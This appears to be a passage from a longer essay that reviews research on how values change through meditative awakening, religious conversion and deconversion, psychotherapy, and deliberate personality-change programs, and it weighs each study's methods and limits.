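### Whether awakening replaces values or clarifies them

Without such studies, people argue from experience. On internet forums, meditators and skeptics dispute what happens to a person's values at *awakening*, a lasting shift that Buddhist traditions describe in different ways. It usually involves recognizing that the sense of being a separate self is an illusion, and craving much less. People who say they have experienced it often report that their old ambitions no longer motivate them.

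One side regards this as value drift. A novelist who meditates to cure her writer's block might reach awakening and find that she no longer needs to write. She says nothing is missing, but she would say that about almost any life, because meditation has made her content with whatever happens. Her earlier self wanted to write the book and would have refused a pill that removed the wish. On this view, losing the wish through five years of meditation is little different from taking the pill.

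The other side thinks that awakening removes confusion and compulsion and leaves what the person really cared about. Perhaps the novelist wrote because she was afraid of being nobody, and expected a good review to end the fear. Once the fear is gone, she no longer has that reason to write. She still feeds her children, comforts her friends and prefers kindness to cruelty, and she may act on these values more readily because she is less preoccupied with herself. On this view, she has lost an instrumental value and kept her final ones.

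Each description could be true of some people, or of some wishes in the same person. The second is harder to test, because its defenders can say that any value that disappears must have been a compulsion. Ammann's complaint about deeper values that people name only after the change applies here too. The second description would be more convincing if the novelist had said beforehand which of her wishes depended on fear. She could have asked herself whether she would still want to write the book if she already felt at peace without it. If she had answered yes and stopped anyway, clarification would be a poor description of what happened to her.

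The answer could still be mistaken, since people often don't know why they want things. A defender could reply that only an awakened person can tell, but then nobody else could check the claim. The evidence on detachment is another reason for caution, because a person can find it hard to tell feeling at peace from feeling cut off. Her children and friends may be better judges. If they find her warmer and more attentive, that gives some support to the second description, and if they find her pleasant but absent, that gives some support to the first.

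The two sides also make different predictions about groups. If awakening clarifies what each person already cared about, then a soldier, a nurse and a novelist who practice in the same community should differ in their priorities afterwards in much the same ways as before. If it replaces their values, their priorities should become more like one another's, and perhaps more like their teacher's. Researchers could test this by recording people's values before those people join.

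## Religious conversion and loss of faith

Psychologists have studied religious conversion by surveying large groups of people for years, during which some joined a church or left one. They therefore know what these people valued before anyone knew who would join or leave.

In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) concluded from earlier research that conversion hardly affects basic traits such as the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). But it can transform a person's goals, attitudes, behavior, identity and sense of what life means. They thought this was true of both sudden and gradual conversions, and of both old and new religions. Saroglou (2015), in *Personality and Religion*, gives a reason to expect this difference. Basic traits depend heavily on genes and temperament,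 whereas values and identity develop later in life and respond more to culture.

Paloutzian and colleagues also admitted that most of their evidence was weak. Researchers had usually asked converts to remember what they used to be like, or had surveyed believers and nonbelievers once and compared them.

### Values before and after conversion

The best evidence on values comes from *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2017), which followed Chinese adults recruited mainly in Hong Kong and Macau. Of 455 people who were not Christians at the start, 46 called themselves Protestants about three years later. All but two of these converts had previously had no religion. The researchers compared them with 92 people who stayed non-Christian and 92 who were Christian throughout, chosen to be similar in age, sex, education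 and income. The average participant was about 24.

The converts came to care more about benevolence, which in Schwartz's scheme means the welfare of people close to them, while the other two groups came to care less about it. The converts also came to value tradition more, and achievement and conformity less. Interest in power hardly changed among converts but grew among those who stayed non-Christian. Anxiety and stress fell more among converts than in the other groups. Personality change did not differ between the three groups, as Paloutzian and colleagues would have predicted.

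Hui and colleagues tested ten values, and the groups diverged on five. If conversion made no difference and the tests were independent, five or more such results would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 studies. The tests aren't independent, since neighboring values tend to move together, but at least some of the differences are probably real. Any one of the five could still be due to chance. The differences were also modest, with group membership accounting for about 4–6% of the variation in how much people changed on each of these values.

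The drop in conformity moved the converts away from the group they were joining, because Christians usually value conformity more than nonbelievers do. Hui and colleagues speculate that becoming a Christian in a secular society takes some willingness to defy other people's expectations, and that conformity will rise again once the convert settles in. If the first speculation is right, the way a person joins a group can change her values separately from anything the group teaches.

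The researchers measured values only at the first and last surveys, so they couldn't tell whether a person's values changed before or after their faith did. A man who began to care more about his friends in 2010 and joined a church in 2011 would look the same in the data as a man who joined first and began to care more about his friends afterwards.

Hui and colleagues found that neither values nor personality at the start predicted who would convert to Christianity. They saw no sign that future converts already resembled Christians and joined a church to live by values they had, as one might expect if core values guide self-directed change. But with 46 converts and 92 people for comparison, a test on any single value would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time, so smaller differences may well have existed.

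The only predictor of conversion was the belief that there is one true religion. People who held this belief had about 19 times the odds of converting, though this estimate is very rough because there were so few converts. It may also be weak evidence about causes, since a non-Christian who thinks that exactly one religion is true probably has a particular religion in mind.

In *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, Chan, Lau and colleagues used data from the same project. Among 3,248 adults, Christians scored higher on benevolence than nonbelievers. But when the researchers followed 695 of them for three years, being a Christian predicted no change in benevolence, although it did predict a rise in tradition and declines in hedonism, self-direction and security. The Christians in this sample had converted almost ten years earlier on average, so benevolence may rise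 around the time of conversion and then level off. The rise among the 46 converts may also have been due to chance.

Chan and colleagues also found that values influenced faith. Christians who valued benevolence more at the start became more devoted to God, and more committed to serving others, over the next two years. Devotion to God predicted that people would come to care more about security and less about self-direction, while commitment to service and social justice predicted the opposite. Two people who join the same church may therefore grow further apart in their values if one becomes more devoted to God and the other more committed to service.

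### What converts remember

Converts themselves often describe a much larger change. For *Religious conversion and self transformation*, Stout and Dein (2013) interviewed eleven born-again members of a Church of England congregation in London, who spoke of dying to their old selves, handing control of their lives to God and being less preoccupied with themselves. Even so, most of them thought conversion had strengthened Christian beliefs they had always vaguely held. One man in his forties said that his faith had been dormant, and that what used to be a set of values about being good to people had acquired more meaning. His account closely fits the view that core values survive conversion.

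Converts' memories of how unhappy they used to be are harder to trust. In a 1982 study that Hui and colleagues cite, 80% of converts to four religions recalled emotional turmoil before they converted. Hui and colleagues surveyed people before any conversion, and future converts reported no more major life events than anyone else. Their depression, anxiety and stress, taken together, did not set them apart either, although they were somewhat more anxious than people who stayed non-Christian. Stout and Dein mention one possible explanation from the sociologists Snow and Phillips, who proposed in 1980 that converts search their pasts for signs of crisis after they convert, and that their new religion encourages this.

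Halama and Lačná (2011), in *Personality change following religious conversion*, asked 60 Slovak converts to rate their personalities at present and as they remembered them before conversion. Each convert was also rated by someone who had known them at both times. The converts reported improvements in most traits and a large increase in how meaningful their lives were. But the amount of change that both converts and acquaintances reported was partly related to how religious they themselves were, which suggests that memory or loyalty affected the ratings. An acquaintance's ratings are also not very independent of the convert's if the acquaintance has heard the conversion story many times.

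Studies that measured people's traits repeatedly over time found something quite different. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used eleven waves of data on about 20,000 Dutch adults, 181 of whom converted to Christianity. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) used nine years of data from 31,604 people in New Zealand. Patheos, a website about religion, summarizes their results.

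| Study | How researchers learned about the past | Traits after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Halama and Lačná | Converts' and acquaintances' memories | More emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness |
| Hui and colleagues | Surveys before and after | No change specific to converts |
| Bleidorn and colleagues | Surveys before, during and after | Small declines in emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness |
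| Stronge and colleagues | Surveys before and after | More honesty-humility and conscientiousness, less emotional stability |

Converts remember becoming calmer, but neither of the two largest studies found that they did. The Dutch converts' well-being didn't change either. The three studies with records from before conversion have few other findings in common, so the safest conclusion is that any effect of conversion on traits is small.

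The New Zealand result on honesty-humility is the most relevant to values. The trait includes modesty and a lack of greed, and a person who stops wanting to be rich has arguably changed what she cares about, even if psychologists call it a change in personality. The boundary that Paloutzian and colleagues drew between traits and values is therefore unclear in this case.

People can sincerely exaggerate how much they have changed because they misremember what they were like before. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who took a study skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list did not show this bias. People who expect a program to help can thus see the improvement they expect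 by remembering a lower starting point. Suppose a convert rated her concern for others at 5 before conversion and rates it at 5.3 now. If she remembers having been at 4, she will report a change of 1.3, more than four times the 0.3 change in her ratings.

Converts have stronger reasons than students to remember this way, because their religion teaches them to expect a change from darkness to light. Religions that emphasize continuity might produce the opposite error. A person who believes she has only uncovered what she always was may remember her old values as closer to her new ones than they were, and she would then not notice even a real loss.

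A survey taken too soon after a conversion can also mislead. *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents* (Schnitker, Barrett and Emmons, 2014) mentions an earlier study in which people who had converted within the past week reported a very strong sense of purpose. Those who had converted a month before were no different from nonconverts, and those who had converted six months before reported a moderately strong sense of purpose. Each group was made up of different people, so the differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to rely on a measurement taken in the first few weeks.

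Schnitker and colleagues surveyed teenagers before a Christian summer camp and again a year later. A third reported a religious transformation at the camp, and their self-rated patience, gratitude and sense of responsibility rose more over the year than the other teenagers' did. Because the first survey took place before the camp, the difference can't be explained by teenagers misremembering what they used to be like. But teenagers who have publicly committed themselves to a better life may rate themselves more generously, and those who were already maturing may have been more likely to have such an experience.

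### A randomized religious program

Even good before-and-after records can't establish that religion caused a change in someone's values. A person might marry a Christian, move to a new town and make new friends in the same year, and any of these could change her values. Economists have come closest to isolating the effect of religious teaching. For *Randomizing Religion* (2021), Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan worked with an evangelical charity in the Philippines that taught Christian values and theology to very poor households in 15 weekly half-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose which communities got these lessons. Some communities got the charity's training in health and ways to earn a living without the religious lessons, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the religious lessons alone.

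Six months after the lessons ended, the researchers compared outcomes for 6,276 households. People assigned religious lessons were more religious, and their incomes were about 9% higher. They were no more satisfied with life than people without the lessons, and they ranked their own economic position lower. Two years later, the two groups no longer differed in how intensely religious they were, but people in the communities with lessons were still less likely to call themselves Catholic and more likely to call themselves Protestant.

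This is good evidence that a few hours of teaching can cause religious change, and that people can keep a new religious label for longer than the devotion that came with it. It is only indirect evidence about final values, because the main outcomes were economic. Bryan, Choi and Karlan suggest that incomes rose because the lessons made people more persistent, and persistence would help with almost any goal. Most participants were also already Christians of some kind, so the religious change involved was smaller than a conversion from no religion would be.

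### Friends, workshops and "brainwashing"

The Filipino households did not choose their lessons, but even people who seek out a religion choose only part of what happens next. In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed people joining a small group in California that later became known as the Unification Church, or the Moonies. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) reports that joiners were usually unhappy about something and already looking for a religious answer, but so were many people who never joined. The joiners also formed a close bond with a member, had few outside friends to argue them out of it, and then spent a lot of time with the group. On this account, people often adopt a group's beliefs because they have come to like its members.

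Some newer evidence fits this. Bleidorn and colleagues found that Dutch converts went to church and prayed more often as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not grow. They may have been joining a community before they fully accepted its doctrines. Or, like the Londoners whose faith had been dormant, they may have believed all along and only then begun to act on it.

Hui and colleagues found that people whose closest friends took part in religious activities were no more likely to convert. This does not necessarily contradict Lofland and Stark, because Hui and colleagues asked about friends at the start of the study, up to three years before the conversion. They would have missed the friendships Lofland and Stark had in mind, which often begin when a person first visits a group.

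Stout and Dein describe how an ordinary parish makes such friendships likely. A newcomer fills in a contact card, and a member later invites her back. A minister greets her at the door, and there is coffee and cake after the service. Someone tells her about the Alpha course, a six-to-eight-week introduction to Christianity, sometimes held in a pub, through which four of the eleven converts had come to faith. She can then join a home group of six to ten people who eat, pray and discuss the Bible together. Nobody deceives her, and she can stop at any point. But each step gives her more friends who share the same values, so when she asks herself whether she wants those values, she is likely to discuss it with them.

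Critics of some new religions accuse recruiters of brainwashing. The American journalist Edward Hunter popularized the word in 1950 for the methods that Chinese Communists used to change people's political beliefs. By the 1970s, anxious parents and some psychologists were applying it to groups like the Moonies. The psychologist Margaret Singer led a task force on the subject for the American Psychological Association. In 1987 one of the association's boards rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigor, but said it didn't have enough information to take a position itself.

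By then, the sociologist Eileen Barker had published the most useful data in the dispute, a follow-up of about 1,000 people who had attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979 (*The Making of a Moonie*, 1984). Around nine in ten never joined, about 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. If the workshops could override people's judgment, more people should have joined. At least half of those who joined left within two years, apparently without needing to be rescued.

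Barker's figures are strong evidence against the idea that anyone who walks into a workshop is in danger. They are weaker evidence about the few who stay, because a group that affects few people may still affect those few profoundly. Another sociologist, Benjamin Zablocki, defended a narrower idea of brainwashing in the 1990s. He argued that its function is to keep members obedient after they join, by making it feel impossible to leave. A low rate of joining does not count against that idea. The high rate of leaving does to some extent, although the people who left within two years may have been those whom the group had influenced least.

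Zablocki's emphasis on leaving seems more useful than the argument about recruitment for judging who steers the change. It is close to Ammann's test of whether a person can still slow, stop or redirect the process. Someone whose friends, home and job all belong to her church can direct her values less freely than someone who only attends on Sundays, even if both joined in the same way and heard the same sermons. A survey of later approval can also miss many people. By Barker's numbers, a researcher who visited two years later would have met fewer than 40 of the original 1,000.

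### Leaving a faith and still caring about others

Herd's claim that concern for others can outlive the faith that taught it is about *deconversion*, the loss or abandonment of a religious faith. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, followed 632 Chinese Protestants, of whom 188 stopped identifying as Protestant within three years. More than 80% of these became nonbelievers, and a few became Catholics, Buddhists or Taoists, according to Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*

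The leavers' values changed in much the same way as those of people who stayed, except that the value they put on stimulation, meaning excitement and novelty, increased more. At first, about half of the leavers became less depressed and anxious and about half became more so, so distress is as poor a guide to value change here as it is in meditation.

This finding and the study of converts roughly match what Herd's explanation predicts. If helping becomes rewarding in itself, concern for others should rise when a person gains a faith that teaches it and stay at the higher level when she loses that faith. In Hong Kong and Macau, benevolence rose among converts and fell no faster among people who left their faith than among those who stayed. But the two samples contained different people, the rise was measured in only 46 converts, and three years is a short time for a value to fade.

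A survey in Belgium supports the same conclusion. *Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) compared people raised in a religion who still believed in God, people raised in a religion who no longer did, and nonbelievers raised without religion. The table gives each group's average ratings on a six-point scale.

| Value | Still believe | Stopped believing | Never believed |
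|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 |
| Universalism | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 |

The people who had stopped believing valued tradition almost the same amount as those who had never believed, but on benevolence they were slightly closer to the believers. If they were once like the believers, they lost their attachment to tradition and kept most of their concern for others.

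But there may also be a simpler explanation than Herd's. Believers scored only 0.19 points higher on benevolence than people with no religious past, so the leavers had very little extra benevolence to lose. The two groups did not differ meaningfully on universalism, which is concern for everyone and not only for people close by. Herd's Christian helped the poor, most of whom were presumably strangers to him, and that fits universalism at least as well as benevolence. His concern may have survived because most people around him share it, with or without religion, and his faith gave him only one more reason for it. In research that Saroglou reviews, religious people were more helpful than others toward friends and members of their own group, but no more helpful toward strangers. The Belgian study used a snowball sample that started from one researcher's acquaintances and was mostly women, and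 the believers were on average 15 years older than those who had never believed.

The most serious evidence against Herd concerns the years before people leave their religion. Jarrett reports that Chinese Protestants who later left had, from the start, valued benevolence, tradition and conformity less than those who stayed, and power, pleasure and self-direction more. Hui and colleagues think the leavers' values may have begun to change long before they stopped calling themselves Christians. In New Zealand, agreeableness fell before people left their religion, and Dutch leavers became less agreeable around the time they left. Agreeableness is a personality trait, not a value, and a person can become more argumentative without caring less about anyone, but it is the trait closest to kindness.

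If concern for others fades before faith does, comparing a person just before and just after she leaves her religion will make her concern look stable, because most of the loss has already happened. The lawyer's annual reviews failed in the same way. Alternatively, these people may always have cared less about benevolence than other members of their churches did, and may have left partly for that reason, in which case their concern didn't fade. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to have surveyed the same people five or ten years earlier, when they were still committed believers.

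Former believers' behavior may change even if their concern for others doesn't. Young (2020) reports in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues found traces of religion in both the thinking and behavior of people who had left it. But churches also organize food banks, collect donations and notice who is missing. Someone who leaves may care about the poor as much as ever but give them less because nobody asks for a donation each Sunday.

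## Psychotherapy and chosen changes of personality

A client in psychotherapy usually spends about an hour a week with one therapist, whereas a religious convert learns new values from a whole congregation. Researchers can therefore measure both the client's and the therapist's values and check whether they grow more alike. Psychologists use the term *value convergence* for the movement of a client's values towards the therapist's.

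Most clients start therapy to sleep better, drink less or stop quarrelling with their spouses, not to change their values. If such a client's final values move towards her therapist's during treatment, she did not intend the change, so it is value drift even if it benefits her.

### Evidence for value convergence

In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal published a study of 12 patients and their therapists. Both groups answered questions about moral matters such as sex, aggression and authority, and the patients answered them again after treatment. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapist's moral values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away from them.

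Larry Beutler and colleagues pursued the question through the 1970s and early 1980s, but their samples were often no better, and one study had only 13 pairs of patients and therapists. In a sample of that size, a correlation must be at least .55 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between convergence and improvement were .3, a study of 13 pairs would miss it about five times in six and overestimate it the rest of the time.

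Beutler concluded in a 1981 review that convergence was common, that it tended to accompany improvement, and that patients' values moved most when they had differed most from their therapists' at the start. The last finding looks like evidence of persuasion, but noise in the questionnaires would also produce it. Suppose a patient would normally rate obedience to parents at 4, and her therapist rates it at 6. If she happens to rate it at 2 on the first day and 4 at the end, she seems to have moved two points towards her therapist, although her values haven't changed.

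When Timothy Kelly reviewed this research in 1990, he found that psychologists had measured very different things as "values", from moral judgments to general attitudes, which made their results hard to combine. He also found that convergence was linked to improvement mainly when therapists rated the improvement, and much less when patients or outside assessors did.

### Three explanations

Therapists may simply influence their clients. A client trusts her therapist, confides things she tells nobody else and sees which of her remarks interest the therapist. Their relationship is much like the friendships through which the converts Lofland and Stark studied came to accept a new faith.

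Another possibility is that recovery makes people more like everyone around them, including their therapists. A depressed man who normally rates friendship at 6 may stop caring about his friends and rate it at 3. His therapist, who grew up in the same town, also rates it at 6. As his depression lifts, his values converge with hers, even if she has not influenced them.

Researchers could test this by comparing the man with another therapist he has never met. If he moves equally close to both therapists, his own therapist's personal influence is not the explanation. But both therapists may have taught their clients the values of their profession. According to Macmillan's *Culture and Values in Psychotherapy*, a chapter for psychology students, nearly all therapists try to make their clients more sensitive, open and responsible, and to strengthen their sense of purpose. To rule out this professional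 influence, researchers would also need a group of patients who recovered without therapy, perhaps on medication.

Kelly's finding suggests a third explanation, that therapists rate patients as improved partly because the patients have come to agree with them. A therapist who thinks adults should put their own needs first may see a patient's new assertiveness as a sign of health, while another therapist might think the same patient has become selfish.

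According to the students' chapter, clients tend to adopt their therapists' values. This is plausible, but the early studies are too small and rely too heavily on therapists' judgment to show how much of the change is due to the therapist's influence. Closer agreement may not be better for the client. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a review of the subject, reports that patients do well when their values are similar to the therapist's but not identical.

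### Whether clients consent

*Values in Psychotherapy* attributes therapists' long neglect of values to Freud's insistence that psychoanalysis was a science. By the 1970s many therapists doubted that they could keep their own values out of therapy. Dragan (1974), in *An Examination of the Role of Values in Counselling and Psychotherapy*, considered it pointless to ask whether values had a legitimate role, since they already influenced how counsellors worked.

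*Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion* goes further and argues that changing clients' values is an integral part of therapy. It draws on training films from 1965 in which Gloria, a divorced woman, has sessions with three famous therapists. She tells one of them, Carl Rogers, that she has lied to her young daughter about having sex with men, and asks whether the truth would harm the girl. Rogers won't tell her, and instead encourages her to find an answer she can feel is her own. That is as neutral as therapists usually get, but it still teaches her to judge an answer by how she feels about it, whereas a priest would have told her that some questions have answers regardless of her feelings.

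In 1986 the psychologist Alan Tjeltveit discussed when it is ethical for therapists to influence their clients' values. He also used the term *value conversion*, since the client's values change more than the therapist's. He accepted that therapists have to influence some values connected with mental health. A man who thinks he deserves to suffer, for example, will probably not get better until he cares more about himself. Tjeltveit was more worried about influence on a client's moral, religious and political values, which goes beyond what the client came for and what therapists learn in training. In *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy* (1999), he argued that therapists can't settle these matters without traditional ethical theory.

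One remedy is to tell clients in advance. Macmillan's chapter mentions psychologists who think therapists should disclose their values because clients tend to adopt them. A religious client could then choose a therapist who shares her faith. But a client who wants to please her therapist would also learn which answers to give. And therapists can only disclose the values they notice. In North America, Europe and Australia, therapists' values mostly reflect an individualism that gives priority to personal desires, and a therapist who has always lived among individualists may regard this as common sense.

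Suppose a woman whose parents came from Korea feels guilty about wanting to move out of their house. Her therapist treats the guilt as a symptom, and after six months she moves out and feels much better. She may have got over a needless fear, or she may have lost some of her concern for her parents. She agreed to treatment for guilt, but nobody told her it could have either effect. A therapist who shared her background might also have missed the distinction, but would be less likely to assume that the guilt had to be removed.

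### Personality change through therapy

Psychologists know much more about how therapy changes personality traits than about how it changes values. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), by Brent Roberts and colleagues, combined 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatment. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who started in the middle would end up scoring higher than about 64% of the original group. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion, and the type of therapy made little difference.

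Real trait change explains these results better than relief from depression alone. A depressed person will agree that she worries a lot, which counts as low emotional stability on a questionnaire, so her score could improve just because her depression lifted. Roberts explains, in an account of the review for clinical psychologists, that few studies had tracked symptoms and traits together, so the team could only test this possibility indirectly. They found that treated groups changed more than control groups, that people who weren't in distress also changed, and that the changes lasted for well over a year after therapy ended.

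Most of the change came in the first month and it levelled off after three months, which surprised Roberts because no theory of personality predicted such rapid change. If the lawyer's traits can change this much by her fifth appointment, she has fewer chances to notice and stop than Callard's aspirants, who change slowly. Judging from Roberts's conversations with therapists, most aren't trying to change traits.

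The average study had only 91 participants. Roberts estimates that researchers would need about 400 to detect a plausible difference between two kinds of therapy, so the finding that the type hardly matters may only reflect studies that were too small. W. W. Norton's *Personality Change* also warns that therapy might have a downside for personality. This is hard to check by studying people outside trials, because many people start therapy when their lives are getting worse.

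### People who choose a trait to change

On questionnaires, 85–95% of people say they want more of each desirable Big Five trait. To test whether wanting to change is enough, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (*You Have to Follow Through*, 2018) tracked 377 students for 15 weeks. The students chose which traits to work on, and a website offered them weekly challenges. A student who wanted to be more extraverted might start by saying hello to a cashier and eventually organize an outing for friends.

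Students who completed more challenges changed more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Completing two extraversion challenges a week predicted a gain of 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, while completing none predicted a slight decline. Once the researchers accounted for completed challenges, choosing to work on one of these three traits made no clear difference to how much it changed.

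Accepting challenges without completing them seemed to backfire for every trait except openness, but this finding is shakier. Students who accepted many challenges usually completed many (the two totals correlated at .83 to .94), so the researchers had little data to separate the effects of accepting and completing. When they looked at accepted challenges alone, the average effect was close to zero. Students who kept accepting challenges and failing at them may also have been having a bad semester for other reasons.

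An earlier pair of experiments by Hudson and Chris Fraley also suggests that good intentions need to be specific. In the first, students who set themselves goals changed less than the others, probably because they wrote things like "be more sociable", according to the British Psychological Society. In the second, described in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), the researchers trained students to plan what they would do in a particular situation, and this helped.

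These students seem to have changed their traits mainly to achieve other goals. Hudson and colleagues point out that students who are unhappy at college are especially likely to want to be more conscientious, perhaps because they think it would help with their work. A student who learns to use a calendar to pass chemistry has the same final values as before. Only 19% chose to work on agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, and those who completed more of its challenges did not clearly become more agreeable.

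In a study by Kemmerly and Jayawickreme, 87 people who wanted to be more compassionate made specific plans and reviewed them every three days for five weeks. They reported an increase, as did another 92 people who worked on conscientiousness. But both groups rated themselves, and there was no randomized control group.

People don't always need to choose a trait for it to change. In a later experiment by Hudson, more than 400 students chose a trait to work on, but half unknowingly received challenges for a different one. According to SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*, students who completed conscientiousness challenges became more conscientious whether or not they had wanted to. Emotional stability improved only in students who had chosen it, and for the others the challenges did nothing or made things worse.

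Hudson suggests that a person can become conscientious through mechanical acts, such as cleaning her room, whereas keeping a journal and thinking positively only help people who want to feel better. If he is right, a school or employer could change some of people's traits without their consent. The students chose to do each task, but this gave them no control over how the tasks would change them. The lawyer was in a similar position with her teacher's instructions.

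### What observers saw

All these students rated themselves, but Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, also asked friends, relatives and partners to rate the participants. In their trial, 1,523 adults used a smartphone app for three months, chatting twice a day with an automated coach that gave them tasks and feedback. A randomly chosen group had to wait a month before starting. More than three-quarters of participants wanted to feel fewer negative emotions, be more conscientious or be more extraverted, according to a later paper on the coaching method.

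People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher at the end, and observers saw an increase of 0.35. People who wanted less of a trait reported a decrease of 0.58, but observers saw a decrease of only 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Observers may have seen less change because most of these people wanted to feel less anxious or upset, which others can't easily see. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

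The observers make this one of the best studies of chosen change, though some of them may have known what their friend was working on and looked for it. The waiting list also provided a comparison for only the first month, because after that everyone was using the app.

Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem in three studies with 2,094 participants. People randomly assigned either to improve themselves or to accept themselves as they were moved closer to their ideal personalities and felt better, but so did people on a waiting list, by about the same amount. *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* suggests that advertisements for such studies attract people who are ready to change and lead them to expect it. In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, however, Stieger's waiting group did not change in the desired direction,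 so expectation may matter more in some studies than in others.

Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024) combined seven studies of programs for chosen personality change. The supplement to *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* reports an average change of 0.22 from before the program to after it. For comparison, they estimated that people who strongly want to change a trait change by 0.14 in three months without a program, and that young adults in general change by 0.04. If these figures are comparable, the programs add only about 0.08.

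| Study | Evidence | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | 207 studies, mostly of therapy | 0.37 |
| Haehner and colleagues | Seven studies of chosen change | 0.22 |
| Stieger and colleagues | Self-ratings | 0.52 for increases, 0.58 for decreases |
| Stieger and colleagues | Observers' ratings | 0.35 for increases, 0.22 for decreases (not significant) |
| Krämer and colleagues | Self-ratings compared with a waiting list | No significant difference |

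Krämer and colleagues also asked people to describe their ideal personality. Over the study, people's descriptions of themselves moved closer to their ideals, while the ideals stayed the same, even among people who had been told to accept themselves and might have been expected to lower their ideals. This is some of the most direct evidence in the section for the view that core values survive self-directed change, because an ideal personality is close to a second-order desire. But the last survey took place six months after the first, and ideals could still change a lot over ten years.

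### Talking oneself into a view

A person may also want to like or dislike particular things. For example, she may love a novelist's books, learn that the novelist holds views she hates, and wish she didn't love the books. *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2022) calls this wish a *desired attitude* and tests whether people can fulfil it just by thinking.

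In the first experiment, 324 Canadian and 700 American students read an interview with an invented politician and listed three good and three bad things about her. Half then learned that she shared their politics, and half that she didn't. They rated how much they liked her and how much they wanted to like her. Then, without getting any new information, they reread their earlier thoughts, considered how clear and certain each one was, and rated the politician again.

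People who wanted to like the politician more ended up liking her more than their earlier ratings predicted. The effect was small. For each extra point of wanting on a nine-point scale, later liking was 0.15 points higher among the Canadians and 0.08 points higher among the Americans. The American result disappeared when the researchers excluded 251 people who had failed an attention check, although most of them had left it blank. Further experiments replaced the politician with an abstract painting, and participants learned that its painter was either for or against fascism. Desired attitudes again predicted later ones.

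Measurement error may instead explain this result. The researchers measured liking in the middle of the experiment with a single question, and single questions are noisy. Participants' answers about how much they wanted to like the politician probably also partly reflected how much they already liked her, so those answers could predict their final ratings even if wanting had no effect. A better measure of liking in the middle of the experiment would help to settle this.

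If the effect is real, it suggests another route to value convergence. A client who admires her therapist may wish she cared less about what her mother thinks. At home she reconsiders her reasons for caring and finds them weaker than she remembered. The therapist hasn't argued for anything, and the client will truthfully say she worked it out for herself. The result is also hers by Frankfurt's standard, since she now has the desire she wanted to have, but that doesn't settle whether she got the wish to change from her therapist.

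### Experiments that set out to change values

A few psychologists have tried to change people's values on purpose. In the late 1960s, Milton Rokeach did this with a method he called *self-confrontation*. He had students at Michigan State University rank 18 values, then showed some of them that their fellow students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that these students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that people who ranked equality low tended to have less sympathy for civil rights demonstrations.

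More than a year later, these students still ranked equality higher than they had at first, and the increase was larger than in a control group that had only ranked the values. They were also more likely to answer a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The letter had no visible connection with the experiment, so the students weren't just telling Rokeach what he wanted to hear. This is a remarkable result for less than an hour's work, and much better evidence of value change than a questionnaire filled in at the end of a course.

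Rokeach thought the method worked because people want to see themselves as decent and competent, and those who were dissatisfied with what they learned about themselves changed most. On this account, the students corrected a value by a standard they already accepted, which fits the view that some changes are improvements. But Rokeach chose which inconsistency to point out. The same students might have ranked ambition and family just as inconsistently, and a different experimenter could have pointed that out and led them to value family more.

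Joel Grube, Daniel Mayton and Sandra Ball-Rokeach reviewed the research on self-confrontation in 1994 and concluded that it could produce lasting changes in values. Grube and Ball-Rokeach had both worked on the method with Rokeach, so an independent review that reached the same conclusion would be stronger evidence.

More recent experiments use Schwartz's values. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) had students in the United States and Israel do exercises about why helping others matters, including writing to persuade themselves that it does. Across three experiments with 142 students, benevolence rose compared with a control group taught that personality is flexible. In one experiment the increase lasted at least four weeks, and in another students became more willing to volunteer.

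Gregory Maio and colleagues (2009) found that when they got people to care more about one value in Schwartz's circle of values, the values on the opposite side became less important to them. A manager who takes a course to become more ambitious may therefore come to care less about other people's welfare without intending to. Some of the drop Maio and colleagues measured could come from correcting the scores for each person's average.

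### Clarifying values instead of changing them

Some therapists try to avoid the problem by helping clients act on the values they already have, without trying to change those values. The best-known example is *acceptance and commitment therapy*, which Steven Hayes and colleagues developed from the 1980s. A therapist might ask a client to imagine what she would like people to say about her at her funeral. The client might also rate how important ten areas of life are to her, such as family, work and friendship, and how well her actions in the past week fitted each rating. If she rates friendship at 10 but hasn't phoned a friend since March, she and the therapist plan a phone call.

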